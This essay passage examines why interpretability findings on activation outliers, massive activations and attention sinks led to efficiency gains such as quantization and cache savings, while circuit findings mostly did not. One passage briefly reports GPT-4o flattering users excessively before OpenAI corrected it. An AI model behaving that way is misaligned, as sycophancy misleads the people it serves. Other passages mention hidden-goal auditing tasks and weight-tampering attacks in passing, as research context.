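Outlier features have a similar history. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020), Luo, Kulmizev and Mao found a few dimensions with consistently large values in BERT and its variant RoBERTa. They were studying the geometry of the models' vectors and concluded that these dimensions were a major reason the vectors point in similar directions.

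*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) measured how much BERT depends on its outlier dimensions. After normalization, BERT multiplies each dimension by one learned number and adds another. The paper counted a dimension as an outlier if both numbers were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. The standard BERT model has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Across its 12 layers, they account for 48 of the model's about 110 million learned numbers.

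Setting those 48 numbers to zero raised BERT's loss on guessing hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, so the correct word typically got about a ninth of its earlier probability. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen numbers of the same kind raised the loss only to 2.31. Removing the two dimensions after fine-tuning lowered a model's score on a sentence-similarity task by 44 points, while removing them before fine-tuning lowered it by less than 2.

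Kovaleva and colleagues suggested uses for their findings on outliers. An attacker could ruin a model by changing a handful of numbers, so they advised companies to check that a deployed model's files hadn't changed. They thought the growth of outliers might show when training was complete, and that people who prune models should consider whether the weights they remove share a position. They also suggested that developers might improve or speed up training by choosing starting weights that encourage outliers.

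The last suggestion is the opposite of engineers' later goal of preventing outliers. Quantization isn't among the suggestions. Kovaleva and colleagues didn't test any of them, though they did train a small BERT to see when outliers appear. They note that others remove weights to save resources, while their own purpose was analysis.

### The same outliers at Qualcomm

Four months later, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) found the same outliers while working on compression, in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. They worked for the chip maker Qualcomm and wanted BERT to run on small devices. Rounding its weights and activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on eight language tasks from 83.06 to 71.03. Rounding only the weights did not lower the score (83.23), but rounding only the activations lowered it about as much as rounding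 both (70.25).

To find the activations responsible, they left one kind unrounded at a time and rounded the rest. One task was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which a model can get right about half the time by guessing. Accuracy on this task stayed between 50% and 52% for four of the five kinds, but rose to 89.73%, close to the original 91.58%, when they left the residual stream after the feed-forward blocks unrounded.

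Bondarenko and colleagues then examined those values and found outliers in a few fixed dimensions, often at separator markers. The outliers caused heads in the next layer to attend to the markers. They had therefore connected the sink described in Clark and colleagues' paper, which they cite, with the kind of outlier that Kovaleva and colleagues had just reported.

They also proposed three remedies. Keeping 22% of the activations at 16 bits brought the average score back to 82.43. Sorting the dimensions by range and dividing them into six groups, each with its own step size, put the outliers in the same group and gave 82.45. Training the model with the rounding in place gave 83.26.

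Even then, nobody had measured a faster model. Bondarenko and colleagues simulated the rounding in ordinary arithmetic and didn't time it on a device. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) repeated part of the work on a consumer graphics card. Keeping the sensitive parts at 16 bits brought accuracy back up from 54.33% to 89.42%, but the 8-bit model took 58.6 milliseconds per batch, compared with 58.4 for the original. The software still ran mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. Knowing about the outliers helped only once someone had written software that could calculate in 8 bits, as Dettmers and colleagues did in 2022.

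### How much did the aim matter?

The BERT papers support part of the selection explanation. Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues made the relevant observations but didn't connect them with quantization. Bondarenko and colleagues were working on a compression problem, and described the outliers and tried three remedies in the same paper.

However, analysts came across these patterns without an engineering problem to solve, while studying grammar, vector geometry and normalization. Su and colleagues begin their history of sink research with practical uses, but even they describe the pattern in BERT as a sink, so observation came before use.

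The selection explanation also predicts that engineers who start from circuits should do about as well as those who start from outliers. The few attempts so far don't support this. Attribution-based pruning produced a separate model for each task, and Kialy and Ben-Artzi made fine-tuning more efficient without using any discovered circuit. The best evidence for the explanation is RazorAttention, which used induction heads to shrink the cache. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since far more engineers have probably worked on quantization than on circuits.

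Many circuit researchers wanted to make AI systems safer, not more efficient. Orgad and colleagues report that some even regard performance improvements as a "dual use" problem. If researchers mostly find what they are looking for, circuits should at least have made models safer. But in August 2025, Potts wrote that he still could not point to a case where they had. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had begun to flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit findings played no part in noticing or fixing it.

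Anthropic examined a Claude model's internal activations during a safety audit that year, which was some progress. But if circuit findings have been slow to help even with safety, a lack of interest in efficiency can't be the only reason they have led to so few efficiency gains.

### What the field rewards

Researchers' aims depend partly on what gets them published and cited. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how interpretability affects the rest of language-processing research. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers from every paper at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cite, and the papers that cite them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom worked on topics other than interpretability, and sorted 556 influential or influenced papers by theme.

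Researchers outside interpretability use its work. Of 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside the field did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential models, methods and datasets acknowledge interpretability but are probably not driven by it.

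Survey respondents rated how important interpretability was to five areas of research. Engineering of large language models came last, with 31% calling interpretability unimportant. For work on bias, 72% called it very important. When respondents explained why the field mattered, 90% mentioned understanding what models can and can't do, and 50% mentioned improving what they can do. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," objected to measuring the field's usefulness at all.

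These answers fit the idea that interpretability has the most influence where its researchers focus. They are weaker evidence about circuits, because Mosbach and colleagues count any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems as interpretability. Their starting set of papers also leaves out the main machine-learning conferences and the company blogs and forums where much circuit research appears.

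Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, blame incentives more directly. They argue that researchers can publish an interpretability paper for a new method alone, without showing that anyone can use it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Kovaleva and colleagues' paper, which lists uses without testing them, shows how little evidence of usefulness a paper needs. Orgad and colleagues also report that at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. That figure doesn't show that incentives caused the problem, and they concede that the rest of machine learning shares some of these habits.

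Their point about feedback explains more of the contrast with quantization. Interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of success and often compare their methods only with one another. Someone who compresses a model can measure its perplexity and quickly find out whether the idea worked. A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how the researcher runs the test, so it is a much weaker guide to what to try next.

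*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) recommends giving interpretability similar feedback by attaching projects to measurable tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. A project can begin in curiosity, but its findings should eventually be tested on such a task. The purpose is still safety, so following this advice may not produce many efficiency gains.

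### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, answered Nanda at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field with glassmaking in Venice. By 1600 the city's artisans were grinding fine glass into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used the same glass to make a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because the telescope let them see distant ships hours earlier. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing useful to look for, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

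A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, since he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post. Bau's own question is what it means to think, and he wants researchers to pursue it "even if there is no practical reason."

Orgad and colleagues also attribute to him the more practical argument that nobody can yet predict which techniques will become useful. The BERT papers support it well. Clark and colleagues were studying grammar when they suggested that some heads had learned to do nothing, and four years later Bondarenko and colleagues used that idea to design attention that prevents outliers. But the Qualcomm group had first found the outliers through its own rounding tests, so engineers would probably have dealt with them anyway, though perhaps with a poorer understanding of the cause.

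### Does research on outliers count as interpretability?

If interpretability includes the work on activation outliers and attention sinks, as Potts holds, then one field produced both the useful findings and the mostly unused ones. The difference would have to come from something within the field, such as its methods or the things it studies. If that work was efficiency engineering instead, it is hardly surprising that it led to more efficiency gains than interpretability did.

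Potts complains about sceptics who define interpretability so narrowly that any analysis that improves a model counts as engineering, which can make the field look useless by definition. But his own definition is too broad. He says that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts better ways of encoding position as interpretability "in a broad sense". By that standard, almost any careful engineer is an interpretability researcher, and the field could hardly fail to be useful.

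The choice also affects the statistics. Mosbach and colleagues trained a program to assign papers to fields based on their titles and abstracts. It was right 78% and 88% of the time on two sets of papers with known labels. Such a program would probably put *LLM.int8()* under efficient methods, although much of the paper is about where outliers occur and how they grow. That analysis would then count toward interpretability only if another paper cited earlier interpretability work.

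The BERT papers by Clark et al. and Kovaleva et al. were interpretability research by any reasonable definition, and they described the same kinds of patterns that engineers later used. Some of the useful observations therefore came from within the field, however the later work is classified.

### Could companies be using circuits without saying so?

AI companies may also use circuits in ways they haven't published. Mosbach and colleagues' survey can't show whether they do, because only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. Anyone who took the cautious side in the 2023 debate over publication would have withheld results that showed circuits to be useful, while still publishing harmless ones.

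Open models provide a partial check because anyone can inspect their architecture. OpenAI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek describe the sink biases in theirs. A new component based on a circuit would be just as visible, though outsiders might not recognise where the idea came from. If a circuit had only helped a company decide which training data to use or which experiments to skip, inspecting the released model would not reveal it. Companies have the same commercial reasons to keep quiet about new ways of handling outliers, so their unpublished work could narrow or widen the gap between outliers and circuits.

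## Which properties made a finding usable by engineers?

BERT's outliers became useful to engineers although the people who first described them had no such use in mind. Engineers who deliberately started from circuits have mostly saved little. So researchers' aims can't be the whole explanation, and something about the findings themselves probably mattered too. Five properties are plausible candidates:

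- Generality: the finding holds for nearly all texts in a given model, and for most models an engineer might want to run.
- Cost: it concerns something that takes up a lot of memory or time, or that stops engineers from reducing them.
- Cheap detection: an engineer can locate it in a new model with little computation.
- Safe change: a small change to the weights, the cache or the software can exploit it and leave the model's other behaviour almost intact.
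- Familiar metric: the benefit shows in numbers engineers already track, such as perplexity, benchmark accuracy, memory and speed.

Outlier features have all five properties and the indirect-object circuit has almost none, so comparing the two can't show which properties matter. Identifying the ones that matter requires findings that have only some of the five.

### How general are spikes and sinks?

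Sun and colleagues at New York University put every item in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checked whether it produced a massive activation. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items did. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their vectors had hardly moved from their starting values. Vocabulary items rarely produced massive activations at later positions. An engineer can therefore count on a massive activation at the first position without knowing what the text will be.

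Hybrid models were a harder test because earlier explanations of massive activations relied on every layer using ordinary attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, from August 2026, reports that massive activations still occur in these models but follow a different pattern. The large values build up just before each full attention layer and usually shrink after it. When full attention layers are close together, the values stay high between them, and the pattern approaches that of an ordinary transformer.

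Ten small hybrids were tested on 500 texts, including prose, mathematics, code and several languages. In 99.4% to 100% of cases, the sink token's largest value in a run of linear attention layers came right before the next full attention layer. In models trained with a single full attention layer at different depths, the spike moved with that layer. The same pattern appeared in 12 released models from four families, with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters.

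The position of the spikes is consistent across more models than their size is. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, three of the four models without massive activations were versions of Qwen3.5, a hybrid whose full attention layers have output gates. Qwen3.5 still has spikes in the expected positions, but they are small.

Sinks also depend on developers' design choices. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with 8 dimensions per head instead of 128, keeping the number of heads the same, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.1%. But perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3, so developers have good reason not to use such small heads.

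A method based on outliers does little harm when a model has none. SmoothQuant calculates its factors from measured activations, so if no column has unusually large values, the factors are all similar and the rounding hardly changes. A method that kept only the components of a circuit would damage the model wherever it also depended on other components.

### Do circuits recur?

Some circuits recur across models and tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model than the one Wang and colleagues studied. It then compared that circuit with one for a different task, naming the colour of one of several objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads.

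In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 saved versions of each. They looked for circuits that perform four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and required each circuit to reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance.

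The models' procedure for the indirect-object task stayed stable once it formed and was similar in small and large models. In the versions tested, the heads that make the final choice of name accounted for more than 70% of the model's performance on the task. But individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the head that had been best at continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function, and a head six layers later took over.

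Tigges and colleagues conclude that studying circuits in small models can teach researchers about larger ones. That is encouraging for understanding the procedure a circuit carries out, but an engineer also needs to know which heads are involved, and those differ from model to model. Circuits in larger models also had more components.

Other studies also suggest that a circuit found in one model may not carry over to another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a very small Pythia model that differed only in their random starting points. The copies learned to interpret ambiguous words along similar paths, but their most important heads were in different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that two models of computer code devoted circuits to the same concepts but processed them at different depths. A comparison of only two models can't show what caused the difference.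 *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that researchers rarely check circuits in new settings, and that a circuit may not reappear when the same model is retrained from a different starting point.

But outliers aren't in the same place in every model either. Their columns change with the random initialization, and the block that produces the spike is the 4th of 64 in Llama-2-7B and the 14th of 72 in Qwen3-8B. Engineers could still use them, so a finding doesn't have to be in the same place in every model to be usable.

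A more important property is that the finding has the same location within a model for every input. SmoothQuant's fixed scaling factors work because the outlier columns are the same for every text. A circuit's components, however, can change with the wording of the prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this with 32 variants of four tasks, including the indirect-object task and arithmetic. It searched for a circuit for each variant, then tried that circuit on other variants of the same task. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, the circuits often failed to transfer.

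Overlap between circuits, measured as the share of edges in either circuit that were in both, was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other's variant and 0.54 when both did. An engineer would therefore have to test a circuit on each kind of prompt, even if it resembled a circuit known to work there.

The evidence is mixed enough that *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) advises researchers not to assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it will fail there. It cites one study in which the indirect-object circuit carried over to new prompts, but with extra connections. That uncertainty is workable in research, but not in software that permanently removes part of a model, unless someone checks the result on everything the model has to do.

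### How much can one behaviour save?

Even a perfectly reliable circuit would have to concern something the model does often. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a circuit lets the software skip 80% of the computation whenever the model performs one behaviour, and that this behaviour makes up 0.1% of the tokens the model processes. If *f* is the share of tokens and *s* is the saving on each of them, the overall saving is at most

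$$f \times s = 0.001 \times 0.8 = 0.0008 = 0.08\%$$

The real saving would be smaller, because the software would also have to detect when the behaviour was about to occur. A detector the size of one attention head in GPT-2 small would have about 0.17% as many parameters as the model. If its computation were proportional to its size, running it on every token would take twice as much computation as the circuit saved. Memory use wouldn't fall, since the whole model would have to stay loaded for the other 99.9% of tokens.

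Halving the number of bits in every weight, by contrast, halves the memory the weights need, whatever the text. An engineer would need 625 circuits like the imaginary one to save half of the computation, and they would have to cover behaviours that don't overlap and together make up 62.5% of all tokens.

These numbers are invented, and a more common behaviour would allow a larger saving. But improving the circuit can't make up for low coverage, because skipping all of the computation on 0.1% of tokens would save only 0.1% of the total.

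This limit doesn't apply to retrieval heads, because engineers use them to decide which other heads can work with a shorter cache. RazorAttention shortens those caches, which saves memory on any long text. The indirect-object circuit also shows which heads aren't needed, but only for one kind of sentence.

### Successor heads: general but not costly

Successor heads separate generality from cost better than any other known case. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe attention heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, so that "Monday" raises the score of "Tuesday" and "1" raises the score of "2". To find them, they calculated how a head would affect the next-token scores if it attended only to a token *t*:

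$$\mathrm{scores}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

*W*<sub>E</sub> turns the token into a vector, MLP<sub>0</sub> is the first feed-forward block, *W*<sub>OV</sub> combines the head's two matrices for processing values, and *W*<sub>U</sub> turns the result into a score for each possible next token. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. Gould and colleagues repeated the test with numbers up to 200, months, letters and five other sequences. They call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half the tokens.

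They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The models also seem to represent position in a similar way across different kinds of sequence. One feature, for example, is active for "2", "32", "February" and "second". When the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for five and added the one for seven, the head scored "eighth" highest among the ordinal words. For changes to a higher digit, this arithmetic worked in 89% of cases with the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% with months. It didn't work for days or letters.

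Successor heads are a very general finding by the standards of circuit research. Detecting them also takes little compute, because the test needs only the model's weights and a list of words. But they have led to no known efficiency gain, and it is hard to see where one would come from, because a head takes the same memory and time whatever it does. Pythia-1.4B, the model that Gould and colleagues studied most closely, has 384 heads. Replacing its successor head with something that needed no computation would save about 0.3% of the attention computation.

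The replacement would also have to do more than continue sequences, which accounted for only 38% of the head's total reduction in prediction loss on ordinary text. The head helped complete acronyms too, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD".

The modular-addition circuit shows that a complete explanation isn't enough either, because nobody deploys that transformer and making it cheaper would save nothing.

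### How much does detection cost?

Easy detection clearly helped with outliers, though successor heads show that it doesn't make a finding useful by itself. Chen and colleagues' survey needed no gradients or changes to the models, and fewer texts would have been enough to show the peaks' order of magnitude. When they drew five samples of 1,000 texts for each of four models, the standard deviation of the peaks was at most about 10% of their average.

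Circuits take much more work to find. According to Tigges and colleagues, the most accurate methods need more runs for larger models. They used a faster method based on gradients and still left out the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) because of the computation required. Part of that computation came from searching many saved versions of every model. An engineer would need to search only the finished model, but would have to repeat the search for each behaviour of interest.

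Detection that takes a lot of work can still lead to an efficiency gain if engineers do it only once and use the result for a long time. DuoAttention's training step, for example, has to run only once for each model. Developers can avoid detection by building a sink bias or a gate into a new model, but they have to train that model.

Sinks are also harder to find in hybrids than in ordinary transformers, because the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer. The August 2026 study first used attention weights to identify the sink token, then followed that token through the layers. Easy detection therefore seems to matter mostly for how readily a method spreads to other models, and less for whether the method works.

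### What can an engineer safely change?

Engineers can exploit outliers even though models depend on them. In six hybrid models, deleting only the four largest values at the input of each full attention layer caused a relative drop of 21.9% to 63.6% in average accuracy on downstream tests.

Engineers can safely compress a model by keeping its activation outliers at high precision and everything else at lower precision. The outliers are few and in known places, so this adds little overhead. Similarly, permanently keeping four sink tokens takes up almost no room in a cache of several thousand. Rewrites such as SmoothQuant's are safer still because they don't change the function the model computes.

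The obvious way to use a circuit to make a model more efficient is to delete everything outside it, but this damages behaviours that the researcher didn't study. Attribution-based pruning has the same weakness, although the neurons it deletes take up a lot of memory.

Reuse makes circuit components harder to compress or replace. If 78% of the heads in one circuit also help with another task, the finding is more general, but an engineer has to consider both tasks before changing those heads. The successor head that also completes acronyms presents the same difficulty in a single head. Generality helps an engineer when the same treatment suits every input, as it does with outlier columns. When one component does different things for different inputs, generality mostly means that a change could break more behaviours.

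Developers train new architectures from scratch, so they have no existing behaviour to preserve, as they do when shrinking a trained model. A gate or a sink bias only has to produce a model as good as the old one. This may be why findings about induction heads could influence new designs more easily than they could help anyone shrink an existing model.

### Numbers engineers already track

An effect on a familiar metric is the hardest property to test fairly, because any finding that led to an efficiency gain must, by definition, affect numbers that engineers track. A more informative test is whether those numbers change sharply when someone disturbs the phenomenon, before anyone has exploited it.

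Removing activation outliers or attention sinks ruins perplexity, so anyone who compressed a model or limited its cache was likely to run into the problem, even without looking inside the model. Damage to a circuit is much harder to notice. In GPT-2 small, backup heads make up for most of the damage from removing the name mover heads, even on the circuit's own task, and the effect on average perplexity over ordinary text would presumably be tiny.

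Chen and colleagues show that choosing a metric that suits engineers can also change how a finding is defined. Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't meet the 2024 definition of a massive activation, because its largest value, 7,968, is about 574 times the median, short of the required 1,000. But rounding steps still have to be very coarse to cover a value that large. Some models that fail the definition are among the easiest to quantize, and some that meet it are among the hardest. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the largest activation itself, which tracked the rounding error in their 8-bit test more directly.

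### Comparing the findings

The table sets nine findings against the five properties. "Mixed" means that the evidence differs between models or uses.

| Finding | General | Costly | Cheap to detect | Safe to exploit | Familiar metric | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less memory, often more speed |
| Massive activations | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheaper rounding, with prefix tokens |
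| Attention sinks | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed memory for endless text |
| Retrieval heads | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Smaller cache, faster generation |
| Induction heads | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Smaller cache; share in new designs unclear |
| Neurons unimportant to one task | No | Yes | Fairly | No | Yes | Only for one task at a time |
| Successor heads | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested | No | None known |
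| Indirect-object circuit | Mixed | No | No | No | No | None known |
| Modular-addition circuit | No | No | No | No | No | None known |

Every finding that led to a saving concerned something that used a lot of memory or time. It isn't always obvious in advance which findings qualify, because that depends on the model's size and how people use it, as well as on the finding. When Clark and colleagues saw BERT's heads attend to separator markers in 2019, the behaviour caused no memory problem because BERT read short passages and had no growing cache. The same behaviour became important once chatbots had to run for hours. Outliers likewise mattered much less in a model with 110 million parameters than in one with 175 billion.

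Two cases suggest that a usable finding has to concern something that takes a lot of memory or compute, and also allow a change that works for nearly every input. The neurons that one task doesn't need take up plenty of memory, but removing them can harm performance on other tasks. Successor heads are general and take little compute to detect, but they account for little of a model's memory or compute.

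Generality across models seems to matter less than generality across inputs. A company that serves one model to millions of people could profit from a finding that held only for that model, as long as it held for whatever users typed. The findings about outliers and sinks spread quickly because they held across both models and inputs.

### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues propose a different way to judge whether interpretability research is useful. They rate work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies an action someone could take) and validation (how much evidence there is that the action works). They place the indirect-object paper and the paper that introduced ACDC low on both. They consider such exploratory work necessary for the field and don't mean the low ratings as criticism.

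By the same standards, *LLM.int8()* would rate high on both concreteness and validation. It specifies which columns to keep at 16 bits and measures the effect on memory, speed and perplexity. The table broadly agrees with this ranking, but concreteness and validation are properties of a piece of research, whereas generality and cost are properties of what it found. Kovaleva and colleagues' 2021 paper would rate low on validation because its suggestions were untested. The following year, Dettmers and colleagues exploited outliers like those in BERT. The outliers hadn't become easier to detect, but larger models had made them a more serious problem.

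In 2021, Mor Geva and others described feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory, in which certain inputs retrieve stored information. Orgad and colleagues place that paper low on both scales. Later researchers used the idea to edit facts stored in language models, and Orgad and colleagues place those methods high on both. A finding can therefore become useful years after it is published. The same might happen with circuit research, which is a reason to be cautious about dismissing its early papers.

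Their more detailed criteria overlap with the five properties. They ask whether a finding applies across random starting points, architectures and model sizes, whether acting on it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and whether it beats ordinary alternatives on standard metrics. They have no separate criterion for the amount of computing required, which makes sense because they are also interested in safety and medical decisions.

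One of their criteria is stricter than engineers have needed. They say an insight should ideally carry over to a new setting "without requiring rediscovery". Outliers don't meet that standard, because someone has to find the relevant columns again in each new model, but the search takes so little computing that this has hardly mattered. Circuits might also become more useful if finding them again took only a few minutes of computing, even if their components kept changing from model to model.

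Orgad and colleagues also count something as an action only if nobody would have taken it without the insight. That rule is hard to apply to outliers or induction heads, because engineers might have made the same changes anyway.

### What nine cases can't prove

The comparison can't show that any of these properties made a finding useful. It covers only nine findings, and five properties can combine in 32 ways even if each is simply present or absent. Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks also have almost identical rows and often occur together in the same models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

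The cases and the properties also both come from a literature whose outcomes were already known. Some entries, such as "fairly" and "mixed", are judgements that someone who didn't know which findings had led to savings might make differently. The table leaves out unpublished numerical oddities, some of which may have had all five properties.

Other explanations fit the same pattern. SmoothQuant, AWQ, StreamingLLM and DuoAttention all came from one research group at MIT, which is unusually good at turning observations into fast software. If that group had spent the same years on circuits, the table might show more efficiency gains from them. It is also hard to separate the effect of researchers' aims from the effect of a component's memory use, because people who want to save memory tend to study the components that use it.

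A fairer test would rate new findings before anyone tries to use them and check the results a few years later. The spikes in hybrid models are a good candidate because they are general, detecting them takes fairly little compute, and deleting them does a lot of damage. Whether they make compression harder probably depends on the model. In Qwen3.5, they are small enough that 8-bit rounding causes little error, so treating them separately should gain little. In hybrids without output gates, the spikes are larger, and engineers who compress those models should benefit from treating them separately. So far, the August 2026 study reports a gain in capability rather than a saving. Keeping the large values high in the layers between the spikes raised average accuracy on retrieval tasks by 1.1% to 12.6% without retraining.
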